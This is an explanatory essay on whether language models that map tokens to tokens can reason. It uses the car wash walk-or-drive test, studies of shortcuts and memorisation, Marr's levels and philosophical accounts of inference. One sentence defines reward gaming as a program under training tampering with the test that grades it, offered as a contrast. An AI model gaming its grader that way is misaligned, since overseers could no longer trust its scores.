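# Whether a Language Model That Maps Tokens to Tokens Can Be Said to Reason

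## What are the two explanations of a model's correct answer?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models and answer questions on almost any subject, often correctly. Researchers disagree about whether these programs reason, partly because a correct answer has two possible explanations. The model may have worked from the parts of the question that determine the answer, or it may have relied on familiar associations that happen to give the same answer. Critics call the second cheating, and some doubt that a program that turns one string of words into another could do anything else.

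### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "drive" is usually a single token, while a rare word splits into several. The user's question, or prompt, reaches the model as a sequence of tokens. The model then uses the prompt and its parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer set during training, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the main phase of training, software runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later phases reward answers that people prefer or that pass a check, but the finished model still takes in tokens and outputs probabilities.

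One such step yields one token. To get a whole answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It stops when the model produces a token that marks the end. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

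The bar means "given". The software usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers on different runs. A model that gives "drive" a probability of 70% will answer "drive" in about seven runs out of ten.

Calling a language model a token-to-token mapping describes only its inputs and outputs, and leaves open how the model computes next-token probabilities from the prompt.

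Many current models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text, before the final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the practice to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have trained models to do this without being asked, but the underlying mechanism is the same. According to the blog post *What is reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT models use special marker tokens to set the chain of thought apart, though it is the same kind of text as the final answer. When the model produces the opening marker, other software diverts what follows into a separate stream.

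When a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer, the answer depends on those tokens as well as on the prompt. Each token also requires one more pass through the network, so a hundred intermediate tokens allow a much longer sequence of computations than an immediate answer does, and each pass can build on the text from earlier passes. If the text already contains the sentence "the car has to be there", "drive" becomes a more likely continuation. It is harder to determine whether that sentence also describes what produced the answer.

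### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Each of them recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, many of them about whether language models can infer unstated requirements that people take for granted.

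A larger test, of 53 models, followed within days. Wunderlich describes it in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post on the site of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field for its reasoning. On a single run, 42 models chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". Over ten runs each, 33 models were never right, 15 varied, and only five were right every time. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, cites this last figure as the main result. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. The correct answer that Wunderlich quotes from it starts from the fact that the car needs to be at the car wash, and the wrong one starts from the short distance.

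Li and colleagues measured the preference for walking more directly, using next-token probabilities. They gave seven open-weight models six phrasings of the question, with the car wash 100 metres away, added the word "Final:" after each prompt, and compared the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE. Six of the models gave WALK the higher probability on every phrasing. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to odds of about nine to one and nearly a million to one. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which gave DRIVE the higher probability on all six phrasings, at odds of about eleven to one. Yet the same model had answered "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. The two tests differed in the distance, the wording and the answer format, any of which may account for the different results, so it is risky to read much into a model's score on one version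 of a question.

Models newer than February's still fail in this way. In July, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time.

### Two ways to arrive at "drive"

Li and colleagues point out that a model can answer "drive" without having understood the problem. A model will give that answer if its computation used the requirement that the car be at the car wash. It will also answer "drive" if training has left it with a general tendency to choose driving in walk-or-drive questions, perhaps because driving is the cautious choice. Both models answer the original question correctly, but their answers would differ if the person were going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues built their main study on pairs of prompts of that kind.

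In Wunderlich's records, Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" on the single run. Its stated reasoning was that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. It didn't use the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. On each of the ten further runs, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded "walk". Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right ten times out of ten, while every other Gemini 2.x model failed the single run. A bias towards driving would explain that at least as well as superior insight would, though the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

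*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports how often a model gave the correct answer without the reason for it, or the reason without the answer. In one condition, the experimenters put instructions for structured reasoning inside a long prompt like those used in commercial products and collected 20 answers. Six recommended driving, seven mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, and two did both. So four of the six correct answers omitted the reason that makes them correct, and five answers gave the reason without recommending driving. The sample is small, and the scoring relied on matching patterns in the text. A model may also use a fact without writing it down, so the mismatch in the text doesn't establish what happened inside the model.

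A model can evidently have the relevant fact without using it. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the wash anyway, and then chose "walk". *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with 1,145 tasks that contain a hidden impossibility and many distracting numbers. One plan, for example, involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The paper examines cases in which a model noticed the impossibility and went along with the task anyway. When asked about the same point without the surrounding task, the models could often supply the missing common sense. Wu and colleagues selected tasks that would trip models up, so we can infer little about everyday use from the failure rate. The finding still matters here because the two explanations of "drive" differ over whether the model used the fact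 about the car to produce that answer.

### What "cheating" means here

Critics use "cheating" to refer to several processes. One is memorisation, in which a model stores particular questions with their answers instead of learning a rule that covers new ones. A model whose training text included the car wash question with the answer "drive" could reproduce that answer but fail on a question about a tyre shop. The car wash question is now famous, and Li and colleagues caution that its fame may have raised scores on questions of this type. On a later page from Opper, Sonar Pro, another Perplexity model, recommended taking the car and cited published discussion of the test, including the reason that other models fail it. This is closer to looking the answer up than to remembering it, but neither process shows what a model would do with an unfamiliar problem.

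An association is a learned link between words or ideas that have often occurred together, so that one brings up the other. "Salt" brings up "pepper", and "50 meters away" brings up "walk". A shortcut is a rule based on a surface feature that gives right answers on common cases and wrong ones elsewhere. "If the place is close, recommend walking" is a shortcut that works for a coffee shop but fails for a car wash. "In walk-or-drive questions, recommend driving" is also a shortcut, but it gives the right answer for the car wash. A model can therefore reach the wrong answer "walk" and the right answer "drive" by the same kind of process.

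The genuine mechanism differs from all of these because it reaches the answer through the facts in the prompt that make it correct, so its answer changes when those facts change. In the car wash example, it would go from the wish to wash the car to the need to have the car there, and from that need to the advice to drive. If told that the car was already there, it would recommend walking.

Cheating, in this debate, means reaching a correct answer by a process that does not depend on what makes the answer correct. The word does not imply intent or a broken rule. A pupil cheats in this sense by picking the longest option in a multiple-choice test after noticing that it is usually right. This is different from gaming a reward, where a program under training finds an unintended way to score well, for example by tampering with the test that grades it.

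### An early version of the dilemma

Both explanations already appeared in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, in the LessWrong forum thread *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* One contributor imagined tearing a page out of Randall Munroe's book *What If?* and asking someone to predict the missing answer. Reusing nouns and verbs from earlier pages would work better than picking words from a dictionary, but working out the answer would work much better still. The contributor argued that accurate prediction therefore favours a model that can reason, and that GPT-3 seemed to do so to varying degrees. Another contributor countered that GPT-3 had partly memorised a web corpus that probably contained many basic physics questions with their answers, so some of its successes might come from search, pattern matching and paraphrase.

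Both points hold, because training to predict the next token rewards the right token however the model got there. The torn-out page gives a reason to expect genuine mechanisms where patterns aren't enough, since nothing else would predict well there, but no reason to think that any particular answer came from one, because a pattern earns the same reward wherever it is enough. A transcript from the same thread shows how uneven the results were. Playing Stephen Hawking, GPT-3 said there were eight cookies on three plates that held one cookie each. It then wrote the questioner's next line as well, in which the questioner corrected Hawking and gave the right number, three.

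### Three questions that arguments run together

Much of the debate over whether models "really" reason confuses three questions: what process produced the answer, whether that process counts as reasoning, and whether the difference matters for trusting the model's next answer.

Which process produced the answer is a factual question, though a hard one, and there are possibilities between the two extremes. Quanta Magazine reports the working hypothesis of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Many claims that seem to be about process are more modest. When Li and colleagues call an answer right for the wrong reason, they mean only that the model keeps giving it after they remove the constraint that made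 it right, and they state that they are not making a claim about internal computation.

Whether to call this process reasoning depends partly on what the word means. Two people could agree on every step of a model's computation and still disagree about calling it reasoning, if one requires only intermediate steps that follow from each other and the other requires something more. In a 1976 passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that a programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed to be shown. He thought the programmer would do better to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

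People can decide whether to trust a model without deciding whether to call what it does reasoning. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants right answers for the right reasons, because one can trust those answers, but she grants that the need for this varies. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies on statistical associations that nobody has spelled out, and it seems to work.

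How a model reached its answer matters more when nobody checks the answer. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line, and then it matters little how the model found it. Few people verify advice about an errand before acting on it, and the model's past record is a guide only if the next question resembles the earlier ones in whatever feature the model's process depends on. A model that always recommends driving will be right whenever someone wants their car washed, but it will be wrong when someone only wants to buy a gift card from a car wash 50 metres away.

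## Does mapping tokens to tokens rule out reasoning?

Some sceptics think that nobody needs to investigate how a model arrived at "drive", because a program that maps tokens to tokens could not have reasoned its way there. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A language model is only a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token.
2. A function of this kind only records statistical regularities in text.
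3. A system that only records statistical regularities does not reason.
4. Therefore, a language model does not reason.

People usually skip the claim that recording regularities excludes reasoning and go straight to the conclusion. Including that claim makes the argument valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise. The word "only" is harmless if it means that tokens go in and probabilities come out, but the claim is much stronger if "only" means that there is nothing else to find out about what happens in between.

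### Two ways to add

A mathematical function specifies which output goes with each input. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from the input to the output. Many algorithms can compute the same function. Addition of two-digit numbers is an example with few enough cases to check them all.

Two machines can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by different methods. One stores a table of the sums for all 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs. For 47 + 38, it looks up row 47, column 38 and outputs 85 without doing any arithmetic. The other machine adds by carrying. It adds the units, 7 + 8 = 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. Then it adds the tens and the carry, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and also outputs 85. In general, for 10a + b and 10c + d, it computes b + d, splits the result into a last digit u and a carry k (0 or 1), and outputs 10(a + c + k) + u.

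One machine retrieves its answers and the other calculates them, but both give the same answers to all 10,000 questions. Someone who could only type in sums and read the answers couldn't tell them apart, and "a function from pairs of numbers to their sum" describes both exactly.

The two machines differ in how they fail and in what they need to handle larger numbers. If one entry in the table is wrong, the machine that uses the table gets one sum wrong. If the carry stops working, the carrying machine gets 4,500 sums wrong, each by ten, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits add up to ten or more. To cover numbers up to 999, the table needs another 990,000 entries, while the carrying machine only has to repeat a step it already performs.

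The example shows that a mapping isn't necessarily retrieval, but it doesn't establish that any language model has a procedure like carrying.

### Marr's levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr drew this distinction in *Vision* (1982). He argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

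The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr describes addition as "a mapping" from pairs of numbers to single numbers. He explains why a shop needs addition rather than, for example, multiplication: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register's transistors.

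Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely. He used this to answer a then-popular objection that a computer couldn't do what a brain does, because brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time. He said this was a difference in algorithm, and so no reason to think that a computer couldn't perform the same tasks. The argument from the mapping description confuses the levels in the opposite direction. It starts from a top-level description, "tokens in, probabilities out", and draws a conclusion about the middle level, where a genuine mechanism differs from a shortcut.

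*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models and places the training objective, next-token prediction, at the top level. Researchers understand this objective well because they specified it, but the network acquired its algorithms during training without anyone specifying them. The designer of a cash register can explain how it adds because they chose the method, carrying digits, but no engineer chose the steps by which a language model gets from "car wash" to "drive".

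The word "algorithm" causes some confusion because it can mean either the procedure that trains a network or what the trained network does with a prompt. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), earlier work that applied Marr's levels to machine learning was about the learning process, so it used the word in the first sense. Saying that software adjusted a model's parameters to predict text explains where the network came from, but not how it produced a particular answer.

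### What does training on text leave behind?

The claim that models only record statistical regularities can be read in a wide or a narrow sense. In the wide sense, a regularity is any dependable pattern in text, including the pattern that "47 + 38 =" comes before "85". The carrying machine captures that pattern perfectly, so recording regularities in this sense is compatible with calculating and may be compatible with reasoning. In the narrow sense, regularities are facts about which words tend to occur near which others. A network that stored only such facts would run on associations and clearly wouldn't reason. But whether training produces such a network is an empirical question, and describing a model as a mapping from tokens to tokens doesn't settle it. The sceptic's argument is persuasive only if readers miss that it uses the wide sense to show that models record regularities and then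 the narrow sense to conclude that they don't reason.

The argument that mapping tokens to tokens rules out reasoning is closely related to what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it can't have a sophisticated ability such as reasoning. Millière and Buckner object that developers later train chat models for other purposes, and that the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does.

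In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticize the same inference, which they call "Justaism" after the habit of calling models "just" this or that. They parody it by saying that humans must be "just next-child producers", since evolution selects for reproduction. A simple objective can evidently produce a complicated system. They admit that the parallel is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of web text. They also admit that most of the data and computing power in training still goes into next-token prediction. They make no positive case that models think, so their reply removes a bad reason for denying it without settling the question.

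In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that what a system was trained to do is different from how it does it. His best example is deciding where a line of text should break, which is itself a next-token prediction task. A model has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare that with the usual width. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that Claude represents these quantities as positions on curves that wind through a six-dimensional space, and compares them by an operation equivalent to rotating the curves. This is very different from looking up how often a line break follows a particular token. Alexander also suggests that on a higher level the inside of a model looks like ordinary thinking. The line-break finding doesn't support this stronger claim, because we can infer little about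 how a model handles an errand from how it measures lines.

Millière and Buckner describe a more relevant case, in which researchers trained a small network of the same general design as today's language models to work out the values of variables in short programs. A program might set a to 7, then b to a, then c to b, and the network would have to give the value of c. The network began with shallow rules tied to particular content and ended with a general mechanism for following the chain, whichever variables and values it contained. Training from examples can therefore produce a general procedure. Millière and Buckner caution that applying this result to models trained on ordinary text is complicated.

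Some evidence also supports the sceptic. Ku and colleagues explain that a system trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Tests supported this. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the message was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

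A reliable counting procedure would not favour 30 over 29 by anything like that margin, so these results are evidence against a clean algorithm in that model. They don't suggest pure association either, since it's hard to see how a model could guess an unlikely string of words correctly even 13% of the time without doing some decoding. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the figures may not hold for current models. The important point here is that researchers derived a prediction from the training objective but had to test a trained model to find out whether it was true.

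### The missing logical guarantee

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives the most exact version of the sceptic's case. Højer treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule that assigns a probability distribution over next tokens to each context. The name comes from Markov processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state. For a language model, that state is the whole context, so the next token can depend on earlier ones. If the model can take in at most L tokens, its state is the latest L tokens, including any it has just produced.

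The kernel is implicit, meaning no table of it exists. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 tokens would allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, so the network has to compute the next-token distribution for each context as it comes up.

Højer then defines what logical behaviour would amount to in such a rule. One condition concerns changes to a prompt that preserve its logic. If x is the prompt and t(x) the changed version, the model is approximately invariant when

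V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here κ(· | x) is the distribution over next tokens given x, and V is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. Suppose a model gives DRIVE 90% and WALK 10% when the question ends "walk or drive?", but DRIVE 60% and WALK 40% when it ends "drive or walk?". The distance is 0.3, although the order of the options doesn't affect what the person should do.

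Højer's other condition concerns rules of inference such as modus ponens, which takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

In a perfectly logical system, ε and δ would both be zero. In the car wash test, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended driving in four of ten runs, which would put δ at roughly 0.6 if we treat the whole answer as y and the need to have the car there as part of x.

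Training makes the kernel match text that people wrote, and doesn't aim at either condition. Any logical consistency appears because that text was fairly consistent. Højer concludes that reasoning-like output reflects regularities in the data and isn't guaranteed to be logically consistent. The replies to "just a next-token predictor" don't undermine the point about guarantees, which matters to anyone who relies on a model without checking its work.

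The next step, from "no guarantee" to "no reasoning", is weaker. Suppose a loose wire makes the carrying machine sometimes drop the carry. Nobody could guarantee its sums any more, but whenever the wire holds, the machine still gets to 85 by carrying. An unreliable process can still be the right kind of process when it works. Højer defines reasoning, roughly, as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. Reading that definition as demanding perfect consistency would set a standard that people don't meet either.

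The guarantee is missing because of how developers make language models, not because the models are Markov kernels. A program that ran a proof checker on its context and gave probability 1 to the correct verdict would also be a Markov kernel, and it would be perfectly consistent on that task. Højer accepts that the operations inside a real network hide the structure of its kernel, and asks whether these complications should change our view of what the model computes. Højer answers that the model still optimises for the most likely next token, which brings the argument back to the training objective.

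### Where should a plain description stop?

Højer recommends that researchers call what models do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from sample data, because "reasoning" has psychological connotations. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist whom Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, calls it "an engineering fact" that language models predict the next token. He adds that predicting the next token is enough to solve reasoning problems that the model has not seen before.

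Remembering that a language model maps tokens to tokens is a good defence against reading too much into everyday mental vocabulary. "The model realised that the car had to be there" is convenient shorthand when the model's output says the car had to be there and its advice fits. But when we say that a friend realised something, we also assume that she has a view of the world, that she can check it, and that she will probably still hold it tomorrow. None of that follows from a line of text. The same caution applies to saying that the model "just matched a pattern", which is also a claim about a process that the speaker may not have examined.

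Grzankowski and colleagues ask why a reductive description of a language model should stop at tokens, when one could insist that the model only does linear algebra. Hardly anyone calls models "just number crunchers", however, apparently because developers adjusted the numbers to predict tokens. By the same reasoning, Grzankowski and colleagues argue, we should take into account the later training, in which developers adjust the model to answer questions and give advice.

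They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer reworked it after children started playing with it. WD-40 was designed to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but the company has not reworked the basic product for that purpose, so on this account it remains a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh. This is a reasonable argument about what models are for, but it has little bearing on how they work. A developer could train a model to give advice and end up with one that does so entirely by shortcuts.

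Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that the "just" view doesn't explain why a model is good at some tasks and poor at others. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so that can't explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. They compare the "just" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only things natural selection acts on. Biologists found they also had to look at how genes work together in a genome and how organisms deal with their surroundings. In the same way, describing how a model assembles sentences token by token leaves out the structure it has learned.

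However, Grzankowski and colleagues describe that structure as networks of associations among tokens. A sceptic could accept this description, since association is what the sceptic already suspected. Grzankowski and colleagues' argument shows that "next-token predictor" explains too little, but it doesn't show that the missing explanation involves reasoning.

### What follows from the description

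Because a language model maps tokens to tokens, its output depends only on the context, the parameters and the random choice of a token. If the car is already at the car wash and nobody has mentioned it, that fact can't affect the advice. A language model on its own also has no component built to enforce logic, so any guarantee that its reasoning is valid has to come from elsewhere, such as separate software that checks each step of a proof.

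These consequences hold under both explanations of a correct "drive". To choose between them, we need to know what a process must be like to count as reasoning, and whether the model's process is like that.

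## What would make a process count as reasoning?

Philosophers usually call reasoning from one belief to another "inference". An inference differs from an argument, which is a set of statements with one marked as the conclusion and can exist even if nobody reads it. An inference happens when someone forms a new belief because of beliefs they already hold. Most of the disagreement about inference is over what that "because" involves.

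### Why it isn't enough for one thought to cause another

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of a woman who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. This is an inference, but not merely because one thought came after the others, since a thought can follow another without being inferred from it.

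A process also doesn't count as reasoning just because one belief causes another. In a case Boghossian borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline caused his belief about the stain, but he didn't infer one from the other.

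The cause in that story works indirectly, through a coffee cup, but Boghossian argues that a direct cause isn't enough for inference either. He describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks that there is much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he isn't concluding anything about suffering from his own enjoyment. A language model that went from "50 meters away" to "walk" by association alone would resemble him.

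### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

On Boghossian's account, the depressive lacks a view about how his thoughts are related. To infer q from p, a thinker must take the truth of p to support q, and must judge q for that reason. Boghossian calls this the Taking Condition. The thinker may be wrong about the support, so bad reasoning still counts as reasoning. The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Boghossian's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that took centuries to prove. Someone who knew the basic axioms of arithmetic but no proof of the theorem couldn't infer it from them in one step, because she couldn't see that they supported it.

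Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, asks which of the many processes that people call inference belong together. He says the answer depends on what we are interested in, and he is interested in rationality. He therefore reserves "inference" for processes in which the premises become the thinker's reason for the conclusion, that reason can be good or bad, and the thinker is responsible for how well they reason. Digestion can also go well or badly, but people aren't directly responsible for how they digest.

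Boghossian says "machine inferences" fail this test because any responsibility for them belongs to the people who design, build or use the machine. He also excludes non-human animals and the unconscious processing in human vision. His exclusion of machines follows from the purpose he chose, and he doesn't examine how any machine gets its answers. His test would exclude both a model that worked out that the car has to be at the car wash and one that always recommends driving, so it doesn't help us tell them apart.

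### Following a rule that seems right

In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher John Broome holds that a person reasons when she works on the contents of her beliefs by following a rule. *Broome on Reasoning* (McHugh and Way, 2015) describes his standard example, in which someone believes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the snow will melt, and concludes that the snow will melt. The rule she follows leads from believing p and believing "if p then q" to believing q.

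Following a rule requires more than behaving in line with it, since a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without following a rule. On Broome's account, a person who follows a rule is disposed to behave in a certain way, and behaving that way seems right to her. She doesn't need a further belief about how her premises support her conclusion. The rule may also be a bad one, because Broome treats the correctness of reasoning as a separate question.

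Researchers can investigate whether a language model's computation follows a rule that works for any p and q. It is much harder to find out whether a step seems right to the model, or whether anything can seem right to it at all. If a model writes "that seems right", this is weak evidence, since it might do so only because people often write those words after similar steps.

### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

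In 1895 Lewis Carroll, better known for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". It describes a regress that threatens any account on which a reasoner must first accept that her premises support her conclusion. Carroll's premises are about the sides of a triangle, but the car wash works equally well:

- A. Anyone who wants a car washed at the car wash must get the car there.
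- B. This person wants a car washed at the car wash.
- Z. This person must get the car there.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles protests that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write that as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. However many premises he adds, the Tortoise can accept them all without drawing the conclusion.

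If a reasoner had to accept a further premise before making any inference, it could never complete one. At some point it has to draw the conclusion without first accepting another statement that the conclusion follows. Likewise, a computer program can store the sentence "if A and B, then Z", but it can't derive Z from A and B until a built-in operation applies that sentence. When a language model writes "these premises support this conclusion", it adds to its text but still has to compute the next token from that text.

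The regress threatens the Taking Condition because "taking" sounds like believing that the conclusion follows. If that belief is one more premise, the Tortoise can ask for another, and the regress begins. Boghossian considers treating it as a background belief instead, but then he has to explain how a background belief differs from one on which the conclusion is based, and that basing relation is what his account was supposed to explain.

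Requiring reflection also excludes too many people. In another of Boghossian's examples, two children, Luke and Drew, are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, though he may have no concept of a premise or of one statement following from another. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, holds that robots can't reason if they can't ask themselves how propositions are connected. By that standard, Luke may not be reasoning either.

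By 2018, Boghossian had come to think that the regress could be stopped. On his view, a thinker can take premises to support a conclusion without inferring that they do, because the support strikes her as obvious. Her taking can then guide her without further inference, as a tennis player's general intention to hit a backhand when the ball comes to her left guides each stroke. In quick, everyday inferences the taking is tacit, as the instructions are for someone who has used a phone for years.

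These replies are plausible for people, but they make it harder to exclude machines because of how they work. If a tacit state can guide a step without conscious thought, we need a reason why a state inside a machine couldn't do the same. Responsibility may be such a reason, but it concerns whether the reasoner can be held responsible rather than how the steps are carried out.

Other philosophers give up the Taking Condition, as Wright (2012) does in a comment on Boghossian's paper. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think people gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it.

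### Accounts that require only the right kind of dependence

On functional accounts, a process counts as reasoning if its conclusion depends on its premises in the right way, whether or not the reasoner has a view about that dependence. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts any transition between mental representations as reasoning if it happens because of their content. His example is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It stops doing this for a particular animal if it learns that the animal is harmless. A frog, by contrast, will keep swallowing lead pellets as if they were flies when someone rolls them past it.

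Boghossian objects that the depressive also passes Kornblith's test, because the depressive's thought about suffering depends on the content of his thought about fun. The objection seems right, so a functional account has to specify more precisely what kind of dependence counts as reasoning.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) summarises an account by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum that does this. On this account, a step from one thought to another is a basic inference if the thoughts have parts arranged as in a sentence, a rule built into the system applies to them because of that arrangement, and nothing else intervenes to cause the step. The rule that leads from "F(x)" and "if F(x), then G(x)" to "G(x)" works whatever F and G stand for. The depressive's habit works only for fun and suffering, so it isn't an inference. An inference rule is part of how the system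 operates, not a premise it has to accept, so Carroll's regress never starts. A system can have such a rule and still break it often, provided the failures come from interference.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner requires less. He thinks that inference, in its simplest form, means sorting a new situation by its resemblance to earlier ones. In his example, lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack, though a giraffe elsewhere could give them a dangerous kick. A lioness who judges that a new giraffe is stuck makes an inference on Buckner's account, although she follows no formal rule. He regards inference as a refined kind of association and rejects a sharp line between the two.

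### How association differs from inference

Philosophers who do distinguish reasoning from other processes often look at what can change the link between two thoughts. Gottlieb and colleagues quote an example from Mandelbaum about lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish soaked in lye. Someone eats lutefisk and vomits, and from then on its smell makes her feel sick. She learns that poison on the fish made her vomit, not the lutefisk itself, but the smell still makes her feel sick.

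An association of this kind responds to experience. In what psychologists call extinction, the link fades because one thing keeps occurring without the other, as when she smells lutefisk many times without falling ill. In counterconditioning, a new experience opposite to the first, such as a pleasant one after a nasty one, changes the link. An inference, by contrast, responds to reasons. If she had concluded from her illness that the fishmonger sells bad fish, the news about the poison would give her a reason to drop that conclusion, and she could do so at once.

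If a system merely associated short distances with walking, many examples of short car trips would weaken that association, but an explanation of why a trip requires the car would not.

### The argument that ChatGPT does not think

A more general argument against reasoning in language models comes from Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*. It has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
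2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

Both premises can be true if ChatGPT doesn't think, even though they look contradictory. In this argument, being rational means drawing correct inferences in most cases, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the argument for premise 2 is that any beliefs ChatGPT started from would be about statistical patterns in words. A belief about which words tend to follow "Baltimore" doesn't support a conclusion about the city, so if ChatGPT drew conclusions about things in the world, it would constantly be confusing words with what they stand for. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens.

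The case for premise 1 is that if something never responds correctly to its evidence, we should conclude that it isn't a thinker, rather than that it's an extremely irrational one. Stoljar and Zhang mean this as a general truth that allows for ordinary human error.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject premise 1. They argue that a system that is irrational in the relevant sense makes incorrect inferences, and that an incorrect inference is still an inference. Since inferring is thinking, an irrational system would be a thinker. They point out that a teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong isn't denying that the pupil made one. They also check that several accounts of inference allow for incorrect inferences. Someone can wrongly take one claim to support another, a system could have a bad rule built in, such as "if F, then G; G; therefore F", and Buckner's lioness can misjudge the depth of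 the sand and get kicked.

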